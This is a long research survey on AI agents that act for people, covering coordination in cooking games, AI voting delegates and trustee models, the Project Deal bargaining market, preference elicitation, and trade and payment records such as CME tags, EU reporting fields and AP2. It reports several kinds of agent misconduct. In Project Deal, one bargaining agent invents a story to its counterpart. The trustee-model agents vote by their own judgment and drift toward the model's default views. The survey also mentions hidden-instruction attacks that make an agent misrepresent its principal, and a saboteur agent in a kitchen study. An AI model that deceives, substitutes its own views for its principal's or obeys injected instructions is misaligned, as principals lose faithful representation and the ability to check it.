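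Most of these agents trained in the same kitchen where people later tested them. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, which people would share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that training in many kitchens is not enough. Their self-play agents trained in a wide range of kitchens, yet in Coordination Ring some still preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.

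They used these agents as partners for a final agent, which also trained in many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens that the final agent had never seen, it scored higher on average than five rival agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The final agent's range still depends on the partners and kitchens that the researchers generate.

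In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, a 2026 paper with 40 human players, agents trained with deliberately imperfect partners also generally scored lower with people than with other agents. The paper attributes this to differences in people's experience of the game.

### Language models in the kitchen

A language model learns from human writing, so it may share more of people's expectations than an agent trained only with copies of itself. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several partners that use language models. One, ProAgent, reads a description of the kitchen, infers what its partner intends and plans its next move. With unfamiliar AI partners, it scored about 142 on average across five layouts and both starting positions, compared with about 99 for self-play agents and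 about 119 for the best agent trained without a language model.

However, asking a language model before each action is slow, so the team had a model write a program with two sets of rules, one to predict the partner's next action and one to choose a reply. The program, revised after practice games, averaged about 154 and cut the delay during play by 97%. An engineer can also read the rules and find the one that caused a mistake.

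The advantage over trained agents may be partly due to the comparison using weak versions of those agents. When Yu and colleagues retrained Fictitious Co-Play, it scored about 94 in the Counter Circuit layout with models of human players; the best published result had been about 55. In the language-model comparison, it scored about 40 in the same layout, though with different partners.

Language models also struggle with the cooking itself when they work from images. In *DuoCook* (2026), five models completed between 7.5% and 35% of the orders in a set of 20 kitchens. Each model controlled both cooks, so these results do not show how well it would work with a partner.

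### When the cooks want different things

The team score does not show who did the work. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to their agent partner, with no visible effect on the score. Because a strong agent may also earn many points alone, *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses kitchens where a high score requires two or three cooks to work together.

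A shared score also removes any conflict of interest, so neither cook can gain by lying about what she wants, claiming a larger share or letting the other do worse. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) introduces some conflict by making one of four cooks work against the team, but all four are copies of one language model. The study can show how software handles a saboteur, but not how a person and an agent settle a dispute where both have reasonable claims.

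Suppose onion soup is worth 15 to the agent's principal and 5 to the other cook, while tomato soup is worth 5 to the principal and 15 to the other cook. A mixed soup is worth nothing. An agent trained to follow its partner's preference will make tomato soup whenever she reaches for a tomato, and its principal will get 5 each time. This gives the other cook a reason to reach for a tomato first, even if she would have accepted taking turns. The team still gets 20 per soup, so the total doesn't show the principal's loss, as can also happen in bargaining.

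## Tests of whether an agent chooses as its principal would

A team's total score may not show how much worse off an agent leaves its principal, so some researchers measure fidelity, which is how closely the agent's choices match those its principal would have made. Fidelity is hard to measure because when an agent votes for a person, nobody sees how she would have voted herself. Researchers have to ask her separately, and people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. If a person repeats her earlier answers only 85% of the time, an agent that matches 85% of her answers predicts them as well as her own earlier answers do.

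### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose 1,000 people choose between two options. If they voted in person, A would win by 520 votes to 480. Instead, each sends an agent, and the agents match their principals' choices 90% of the time, which leaves 100 wrong votes. The result depends on whose votes they are:

| Whose votes the agents get wrong | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 52 supporters of A, 48 of B | 516 | 484 |
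| 60 supporters of A, 40 of B | 500 | 500 |
| 100 supporters of A | 420 | 580 |

Fidelity is 90% in every row, but B wins by 160 votes in the last. If each agent errs independently, with the same 10% chance, A wins about 19 times in 20. Agents built on the same model may instead share a bias, so that their errors tend to favor the same option.

An average can also hide who is misrepresented. Agents that match 95% of the choices of 900 people and 45% of the choices of the other 100 still score 90% overall, although random guessing on yes-or-no questions would match the minority's choices more often.

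Some questions are also too easy to show whether an agent can predict individual choices. If 90% of people favour a proposal, an agent that always votes yes scores 90% without using any information about individuals. A useful test therefore compares the agent with a simple rule like this one, and reports errors by direction (wrong yes or wrong no) and by group.

### Copying a voter or judging for her

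Fidelity as a standard rests on the assumption that an agent should choose as its principal would. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether representatives should choose as their constituents would. In their terms, a "delegate" votes as her constituents would, while a "trustee" uses her own judgment about what is good for them. This sense of "delegate" is narrower than the usual one in this report. Edmund Burke defended the trustee model in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment as well as his effort.

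Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two models using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Under the delegate model, each language model predicted how each person would vote on policies. Under the trustee model, it scored the effects of a yes vote and a no vote on that person's welfare, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores with the formula

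U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α is the weight given to the future. The agent votes for the option with the higher total.

Suppose a no vote scores 50 in every period, while a yes vote scores 40 at first and 60 in each later period. At α = 0.3, the later gains are too heavily discounted to make up for the early loss, and the agent votes no. At α = 0.9, it votes yes. The switch comes at about 0.51, so whoever sets α can decide the vote. (In another version, the models gave only one short-term score and one long-term score.)

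Some policies were contested, such as those on immigration and the minimum wage, while others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation. The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without giving it a biography, and called this view its default. On contested policies, the share of votes that matched the default rose from 57–65% under the delegate model to 72–83% under a trustee model weighted towards the long term. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

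The change was much larger for some groups than for others:

| Imaginary voters | Match with default, delegate model | Match with default, trustee model |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

At least 43 of every 100 votes cast for Republicans on contested policies therefore changed sides when the model stopped predicting and started judging.

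On topics where experts agree, the trustee model usually moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. One exception was GPT-4o mini, whose agreement with experts on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%, apparently because its answers depended on how the researchers worded the policy.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five topics, so a move towards the experts was also a move towards the default. The experiment does not show whether the models weighed evidence about a voter's welfare or just returned to their own views. To separate the two, researchers would need questions on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

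The study also does not measure fidelity, because its voters are imaginary and there is no way to check how they would have voted. It does show that "vote as I would" and "vote in my interest" are different mandates. A principal who asks an agent to vote as they would may never find out that it voted in their interest instead, so the researchers want developers to tell users when an agent acts as a trustee.

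### Filling in missing votes

Tests with real people often concern questions those people have not answered. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), uses an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred in each pair. There are 2,211 possible pairs, too many to expect anyone to judge them all.

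Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors trained six language models on some of the answers and tested them on the rest. They compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that a person on the left always prefers Lula's proposals and a person on the right always prefers Bolsonaro's. The models predicted individual choices more accurately than this rule, so they had learned preferences that cross party lines.

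The researchers then used the answers of a random sample to estimate what all the participants wanted. Adding the models' predictions to the sample gave a better estimate than the sample alone. The models need not predict each person very accurately for this to work, since opposite errors cancel in a total. The participants were volunteers, who may differ from Brazilian voters generally, and the models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B.

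Another chapter of the thesis examines attacks in which someone hides instructions in the text that a language model reads during a public deliberation. Such instructions could make an agent misrepresent its principal even if it predicts her views well in a survey, so a fidelity score from a test without attacks may not apply to a contested vote.

Missing votes matter in a different way when a group makes many decisions over time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies voting rules that keep track of who has won before. Suppose five colleagues choose a restaurant each week. Three always want Italian food and two always want Thai. In ordinary approval voting, each person votes for every option she accepts and the option with the most votes wins, so the group eats Italian food every week.

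The Perpetual Quota rule gives each person a running quota. Each week, the quota rises by the share of voters who support that person's most popular choice, which is three-fifths for the Italian group and two-fifths for the Thai group. The rule then picks the option whose supporters are furthest behind their quotas in total. Over five weeks, the group has three Italian meals and two Thai ones.

If one of the two supporters of Thai food stops coming and the rule counts only the four people present, Thai food wins one week in four instead of two in five. An artificial delegate that has learned her tastes restores the original share. One that wrongly votes for Italian food reduces it to one week in five, which is worse for her than having no delegate.

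Shah and colleagues trained such delegates to learn each voter's preferences from her past votes. Each delegate could vote only on behalf of its own principal and only in her absence. This keeps a few people from ending up with many votes, as can happen in liquid democracy, where people can pass their votes to others, who can pass them on again.

The researchers measured whether voters won as often as their quotas entitled them to, how long each went without a win, and how unequal their influence was. Absences made all three worse. When delegates voted for absent voters, the results were typically not significantly different from those with everyone present. This suggests that imperfect delegates can undo much of the damage, though it doesn't establish that the results were the same. The method depends on a record of past votes, so it is of little use to someone who has never taken part.

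### A proposal for shareholders

Most small investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Some managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible signed up in a trial by Vanguard, a large US fund company. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each investor a language model that learns her views and votes for her. They have not built or tested the system.

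The model would estimate the probability that each investor supports a proposal, and the fund would weight these probabilities by how much each has invested. The paper leaves open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, which can change the outcome. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their probabilities of support are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Without rounding, support is 24% + 27% + 9% = 60%, and a fund that votes with the majority votes yes. With rounding, the largest investor counts as a no, support falls to 40%, and the fund votes no.

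The proposal includes several safeguards:

- Investors describe their views when they join and update them regularly.
- Researchers check the predictions against investors' real votes.
- Each investor receives notice of every decision, with the reasons for it.
- She can correct misunderstandings and add context for later votes.
- Outsiders can audit and contest the system's decisions.

The notices would help only if investors read them, and funds face hundreds of shareholder proposals a year. A correction after a vote also cannot change that vote, so investors would need notice before an important vote and time to object. Fulay and colleagues add that it is legally unsettled who bears the fund's duties to investors when an AI representative misstates their wishes.

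They also hope the models could eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had time to study the question. This would make a delegate more like a trustee. The predictions would also be harder to check, because an informed version of the investor is not available to ask.

### Project Deal

A vote offers only a few options, whereas a bargaining agent has to decide what to buy, what to offer and when to stop. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a week-long market in Anthropic's San Francisco office in which agents made these decisions about real goods. In December 2025, before trading began, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading started.

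The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

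In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Forty-four items sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and for $38 through Haiku, to the same buyer. Using all four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20.

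A typical participant made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases in the real market. At that rate, the price differences would cost someone with the weaker agent about $14, on top of the deals she missed. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

Participants did not seem to notice. They rated deals made by the two models almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

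That ranking is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant. They were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and a person might reasonably prefer a bundle with a book she wanted to one with slightly better prices. Still, outside an experiment she would see only one result, so she would be even less likely to notice what a better agent could have done.

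The market offers only indirect evidence of whether agents chose as their principals would have, because no one traded for themselves as a comparison. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. Another agent invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

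Anthropic ran the experiment on its own staff, with its own models, and describes it as a pilot with volunteers. Employees of an AI company are probably better than most people at instructing a model and more inclined to like the results. They were also trading with colleagues, so their agents faced few attempts at deception.

### Which differences between principals survive

If agents choose as their principals would, people who want different things should get different results. In Project Deal, some participants asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but neither instruction had a statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale once Anthropic controlled for asking prices. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. The results therefore reflected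 the prices people stated but were not measurably affected by the bargaining style they requested. Agents could follow instructions about style when it did not affect the money, and one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its principal's request.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found larger differences in an experiment where people wrote instructions for agents that all used the same model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, summarize the results as showing that differences between principals persisted and were even amplified. Anthropic notes that people's demographic characteristics and the way they wrote their prompts both affected how well their agents did, and that this is somewhat at odds with its own result.

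The two findings may be compatible, because a bargaining style chosen in a short interview is only one of many ways instructions can differ. But when differences between people persist after agents bargain for them, this does not always show that the agents represent them faithfully. An agent has represented a woman well if she pays more because she wants the item more. She may instead pay more because she is less skilled at writing instructions and leaves them vague, even though she might have bargained perfectly well in person.

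The choice of model also affects outcomes in ways that have nothing to do with the principal. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, with the payoffs fixed in advance. When models bargained with others from the same company, buyers got about 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Two firms with the same goals and instructions could therefore end up with quite different contracts.

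Project Deal's finding that the stronger model won better terms also did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller when it faced other companies' models. Anthropic could not have found this by comparing Opus and Haiku, because it makes both models. Greater capability did prevent serious mistakes, however. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did.

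Instructions mattered most for how the two sides divided the gains. Liang and Xu told each agent how costly delay was, and these settings explained about 90% of the variation their design produced in the division. A firm that can wait a long time may set its agent to act as if it were in a hurry, or the reverse. An agent that matches the firm's real patience is therefore not necessarily the firm's best choice, just as people may not do best by describing their preferences honestly to a representative.

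### Asking fewer questions

An agent can follow its principal's preferences only if it has some way of knowing them, and people will answer only so many questions. The problem is severe in combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on bundles of items. Six items make 63 possible bundles, and the value of a bundle may differ from the sum of its parts. A tablet and a matching pencil may be worth more together than separately, whereas a second pair of headphones adds little to the first.

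*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) presents software proxies that question a bidder and then bid for her. A traditional proxy asks what particular bundles are worth, or which bundle she would choose at given prices, and gets information only about the bundles it asks about. The new proxies use a language model to estimate the values of the other bundles. The best one also starts with an open question. If the bidder replies that she wants to draw, for instance, the model can raise its estimates for every bundle that contains both a tablet and a pencil.

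The researchers measured efficiency as the total value that bidders got from their bundles, as a share of the highest possible total. The traditional proxy needed ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency, while the language-model proxy needed four, or two with the open question.

That advantage applies to rough answers. To learn a bidder's values exactly, a hybrid that began with the language model and then switched to the traditional method needed about ten more exchanges than the traditional method alone. The proxies also bid only 75% of each value they guessed, to avoid making people overpay, so a bidder could lose a bundle to a rival who valued it less even when the proxy had guessed correctly.

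No people took part in the experiment. GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders and also powered the proxies, so the proxies were partly predicting the output of the same model. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned similar values to the same bidder descriptions, which shows that the descriptions were clear, but real bidders might describe themselves less clearly or value bundles differently from what language models predict. The simulated bidders also answered truthfully, so the experiment does not cover cases where people strategically choose what to disclose to their representatives.

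### Agents that people helped to design

One way to improve fidelity is to let people correct their own agents. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the United Kingdom, using questions about home energy. Each participant completed a survey, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of the participant to guide their agent. In an interview of about an hour, each participant edited the description, compared their own answers with the agent's, and had the agent revised where the answers differed. The participant and the agent then separately answered a new set of questions.

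Ten of the 12 principals strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when principals and agents answered separately, their answers matched much less consistently. Some agents agreed with their principals on nearly every question, and others on almost none. Unlike the principals, the agents never chose the neutral option, and they expressed strong views more often. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides on a plan to slow electric-car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent supported the plan and the principal opposed it. These errors were all in the same direction, like those that changed the winner in the example of 1,000 voters.

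The agents did best on questions where most people agreed. Fell points out that a person's description mattered least on those questions, because an agent could match that person's answer by giving the most common one. Participants could not have noticed this, since each saw only her own agent.

Fell suggests that taking part created unwarranted trust, and calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants kept revising the agent until it gave good answers to the practice questions, so most left the interview having just seen it succeed. People also tend to value what they have helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One thought an energy tariff would usefully discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead stressed the hardship the tariff could cause, and he said the agent had captured what he wanted.

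If a person comes to agree with the agent by moving towards its choice, their agreement does not show that the agent predicted correctly. The person may not have made an error, though, because people often have no settled view on electricity tariffs, and the agent may have raised a point that they would have accepted from a friend.

The study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it cannot show that participation caused the trust. Such a group might have trusted its agents just as much. Twelve participants are also too few to estimate how common the problem is. Still, the results are a good reason not to measure fidelity by a principal's satisfaction, especially when she has only seen the agent answer questions on which she corrected it.

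### Whether a prediction can count as consent

Before the interviews, all of Fell's participants preferred an agent that would advise them and act only with their explicit permission. The bargainers studied by Zhu and colleagues similarly preferred an advisor to a delegate. Permission might seem unnecessary if an agent is accurate, since asking people when it already knows they would say yes only wastes their time.

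Consent is something a person does, and a prediction is only evidence about what she would do. Even if a shop is certain that a regular customer will want another bag of coffee, it may not charge her card until she orders one. In political theory, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that a hypothetical contract binds nobody because it is not a contract.

Doctors may ask an unconscious patient's relatives what she would have chosen and act on their answer, because she cannot be asked and the decision cannot wait. This is an apparent counterexample, but investors and voters can usually be asked, even if they find it inconvenient, and their decisions can usually wait.

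A person can, however, consent to a mandate instead of to each choice. If she authorises an agent to vote for her on certain matters, she accepts that it will sometimes vote differently from how she would have. The agent's prediction of her choice then guides how it uses the permission she has already given. Most of Fell's participants favoured something like this for future uses of their agents, with general consent first, then notice of each use and a chance to opt out. But a person who authorises an agent because she wrongly believes that it matches nearly all her views may not have understood what she was permitting.

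People who have not authorised an agent are a harder case. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports simulations with more than 50,000 AI personas that estimate how absent voters would have voted. The simulations cover 363 scenarios from national elections and from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. More participation is needed, since only 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted in participatory budgeting in the Swiss town of Aarau. But the study also notes that people may have legitimate reasons to abstain, and that abstaining can itself send a message.

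Accurately predicting a person's vote can defeat that person's purpose. Suppose a referendum is valid only if at least half of 1,000 eligible people vote. Of these, 450 support the proposal, 350 oppose it, and 200 have no view. The opponents stay at home because they know they would lose the count, as opponents of Italian referendums have sometimes done under a similar rule. Turnout is 45%, and the proposal fails. If AI representatives cast the opponents' votes, all correctly as no, turnout rises to 80% and the proposal passes by 450 votes to 350. The representatives predicted how the opponents would vote if they voted, but the opponents had chosen not to vote.

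## Records in working systems: marking who decided

If an AI representative can vote on behalf of someone who didn't intend to vote, the people counting the votes need to know which ballots came from representatives. They can't tell from the ballots, so someone has to record it when the vote is cast. Exchanges already keep records of this kind, and payment companies are designing them.

### One mark on every order

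CME Group runs several large futures exchanges, where people and programs trade on an electronic platform called Globex. Since June 2011 it has required every order to carry a mark, Tag 1028, that identifies the order as manual or automated. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012) allows only two values, Y for a manual order and N for an automated one.

An order is automated if software generated or routed it "without human intervention". It is manual if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once. If a trader decides to buy 500 contracts and types the order into a program that releases it ten contracts at a time, the resulting orders count as automated because the program enters them, even though she chose what to buy and how much.

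Suppose a language model recommends buying 500 contracts, and she types in that order without thinking about it. The order is tagged as manual because the tag records how an order reached the exchange, which is weak evidence of who chose it.

Other fields help identify the people involved. A manual order must carry the ID of the person who entered it. A team that runs an automated system may use its team ID only for automated orders. Firms must keep these records for at least five years, and CME Group can discipline those that submit wrong tags. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) replaced the tag's number with a name, the manual order indicator, but kept the test.

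### Two decision-makers in European reports

Investment firms in Europe must report their transactions to regulators, and the reports record who decided to trade separately from who decided how to carry out the trade. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to execute the trade, for example by choosing the trading venue.

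The regulation's stated reason is that whoever or whatever makes these decisions may be responsible for market abuse, such as price manipulation. A firm must therefore give each algorithm a code unique to that program or trading strategy, and use it consistently. An investigator can then find all the trades one algorithm made and question the firm about them.

Suppose Anna, a trader at a bank, decides to buy 50,000 shares in a company for the bank itself. She passes the order to an algorithm, which splits it among three exchanges over an afternoon. In each report, field 57 contains Anna's identifier and field 59 contains the algorithm's code. The regulator can use field 57 to identify Anna if it suspects that she had inside information about the company, and field 59 to trace the algorithm and the people who run it if the purchases pushed up the closing price in a suspicious way.

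The European fields distinguish cases that CME Group's tag treats alike:

| How the trade arose | Field 57 | Field 59 | CME Group's tag, for a similar futures order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna decides, picks the venue and types in the order | Anna | Anna | Manual |
| Anna decides and an algorithm splits the order | Anna | Algorithm | Automated |
| An algorithm decides and executes | Algorithm | Algorithm | Automated |
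| A language model recommends the trade and Anna types it in | Anna, if the firm treats the decision as hers | Anna | Manual |

When several people in a firm make an investment decision together, the firm names the person with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. It does the same for execution, where the choice may also be between a person and an algorithm. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for the firm to choose whom to blame later. But if three managers vote two to one to buy, and the firm's criteria select the most senior, the manager named in field 57 may be the one who voted against buying.

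The article on investment decisions gives no such rule for a person and an algorithm that decide together. If Anna asks a language model for ten promising shares, studies them and picks one, the firm can reasonably name her in field 57. If the model suggests only one share each day and she has accepted every suggestion for a year, her name there is much less informative.

The rules also leave out the client's own software. Suppose a private investor's software agent picks some shares and sends the order through her broker. Field 57 doesn't apply, because no person or program at the broker's firm made the investment decision. Other fields identify a person who decides for a client, such as a relative with power of attorney, but not a program, so the trade looks like the investor's own decision.

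The EU had not revised these fields by the summer of 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which drafts the reporting standards, consulted on amendments but decided in June 2025 not to propose any, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025). Instead, it chose to review several overlapping reporting systems together. The outcome, described in Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, includes a proposal to discourage national regulators from taking action over errors in certain fields. CMS's *ESMA* (2026) notes that further steps depend on changes to the underlying laws.

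The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now wants to simplify it. The FCA's consultation paper *CP25/32* proposes cutting the number of reporting fields from 65 to 52. Trading venues would also no longer have to identify the people who made investment and execution decisions in the reports they file themselves. Mondaq's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting* explains that this requirement has discouraged firms from joining markets and caused frequent errors. The FCA planned to publish final rules in the second half of 2026.

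### A purchase that the user approves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also records what the principal allowed. Google announced it in September 2025. According to Google's version 0.2 release announcement, the company later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards. AP2 is much less tested than the exchange rules, and its sample programs use mock payment services.

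Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a pair of running shoes, and she is available to approve the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes these steps:

1. The agent assembles a cart with a merchant, and the merchant signs a digital record of the items and the price.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from the woman's credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
3. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which covers what she is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers the amount, the payee and the card.
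4. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows her both. She confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with her key.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks the signature and confirms that the mandate matches the cart it signed.
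7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same cart, and then processes the payment.
8. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

The two mandates contain the same hash, a short code that a program computes from the merchant's signed cart. If anyone changes the price or swaps the shoes, the code no longer matches. Ordinary fixed software must carry out all these checks, because AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from taking over a language model. They treat every agent, including the woman's own, as a potential attacker.

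### A purchase made in her absence

If she wants the agent to buy the shoes later without asking her, she approves a set of conditions instead of a finished cart. The trusted surface turns these conditions into an "open" checkout mandate and an "open" payment mandate, and signs both with her key. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs the cart as before. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for that cart with its own key. The credential provider and the merchant each receive the relevant open and closed mandates and check that the purchase meets every condition. If the software does not recognise a condition's type, the check fails. A merchant that cannot tell whether the cart meets the conditions can ask the woman to return and approve it herself.

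| | Purchase she approves | Purchase made in her absence |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | The finished cart and the payment | The conditions |
| What she signs | Both closed mandates | Both open mandates |
| What the agent signs | Neither mandate | Both closed mandates |
| What the merchant verifies | Her signature, and that the cart is the one it signed | The same for the agent's signature, plus her signed conditions and whether the cart meets them |

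In one example from the documentation, the conditions allow one pair of limited-edition gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200, and expire after an hour. The agent buys the shoes for $199. The records show that the purchase was within the user's limits, but not that $199 was a good price or that the agent looked for a lower one. If she had told the agent to "get a good deal", none of these conditions would have covered that part of her instruction.

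In another example, the mandate allows either red or blue shoes, so the agent may buy red even if the user would have preferred blue. A mandate can only enforce preferences that somebody has written into it as conditions, so a purchase can pass every check and still have poor fidelity to what the user wanted.

AP2's *Life of a Transaction* describes the protocol's first version, which had the cart and intent mandates found in PayPal's guide. The cart mandate corresponds roughly to today's closed checkout mandate, and the intent mandate to the open one. The payment mandate kept its name but now also has an open and a closed form. The intent mandate included a plain-language description of the user's goal, which the merchant used to judge whether it could meet the request. The open mandate replaces that judgement with conditions that software can check. This makes breaches easier to prove but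 leaves out whatever the conditions do not cover.

### What remains for a dispute

If the woman complains that she never agreed to buy the shoes, an adjudicator, such as a card network, can collect the mandates and receipts and recompute the hash from the merchant's signed cart. If everything matches, the records show which cart the merchant offered, what the trusted surface signed in her name, and whether the agent stayed within the conditions.

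The merchant and the agent may hold the checkout records, while the agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may hold the payment records. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long these parties must keep the records or how an adjudicator obtains them.

A signature in her name may not be hers either. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, she signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as her bank. In the other, merchants trust the company that provides the agent, and the company signs with its own key after obtaining her consent. If she later denies that she consented, the signed mandate is only the company's statement that she did.

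The protocol also relies partly on the agent to avoid duplicate purchases. Suppose her open mandate allows one pair of shoes for up to $200 from either of two shops, and the agent sends the mandate to both at once. Each shop sees one valid purchase, but together they could charge her $400. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate in this way unless it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Credential providers may block overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. AP2 also does not yet specify how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another, so budgets in longer chains of agents remain an open problem.

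Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that AP2 defines how people express and share their intent, while Mastercard's companion system, Verifiable Intent, provides the proof. The signatures can prove which conditions a person approved, but not that the conditions match what the person intended, since they may have misunderstood the conditions or wanted something the conditions left out.

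### Four questions that one label cannot answer

Suppose the agent buys the $199 shoes ten minutes after the woman has put down her phone. To describe the purchase properly, a record has to answer four questions:

- **Is a person present?** No, she has left.
- **Which person stands behind the agent?** She does, and her card pays.
- **What did she authorise?** One pair of those shoes from that shop, for up to $200 within the hour.
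- **Who made this particular choice?** The agent accepted this offer at $199.

A label that marks the buyer as "AI" answers only whether a person is present. If she had approved the cart herself, the label "human" would be just as incomplete, since the agent might have looked at thirty pairs and shown her one. Each existing record answers some of the questions better than others:

| Record | Is a person present? | Which person stands behind it? | What did the principal authorise? | Who made this choice? |
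|---|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group's tag | Whether someone entered the order directly | No, but the order also carries an operator ID and an account number | No | No |
| European fields 57 and 59 | No | No, but other fields identify the client | No | Whoever the firm names as responsible |
| AP2, user present | Yes, when she signs | The holder of the key or account | This cart and payment | She approved it, but the agent may have selected it |
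| AP2, user absent | Only when she sets the conditions | The holder of the key or account | The conditions | The agent, within the conditions |
| Personhood credential | Whether a person holds the credential | No, by design | No | No |

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposed the last of these. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials. The check relies on something software cannot yet fake, such as appearing in person. The holder can then prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing her name.

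The proof gives her a different pseudonym on each website, but the same one each time she uses that website. If she uses the credential to vote in an online poll, she cannot use it to vote again under another name. The poll's organisers do not learn who she is, the issuer does not learn that she voted, and two websites cannot link her activity by combining their records.

Such a credential could make false-name participation much harder, since someone who enters three agents would need three credentials. The limit applies only within each issuer, though, so a person with credentials from two issuers could vote twice if the poll accepts both. She could also buy or borrow someone else's credential.

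The credential is evidence only that a person is present, and it is incomplete evidence even of that. A woman can prove she is a person in the morning and leave her agent to use the account in the afternoon. Adler and co-authors also suggest that an agent could carry proof that some real person stands behind it. Such proof would still not show who the person is, what she told the agent to do, or who made a particular choice.

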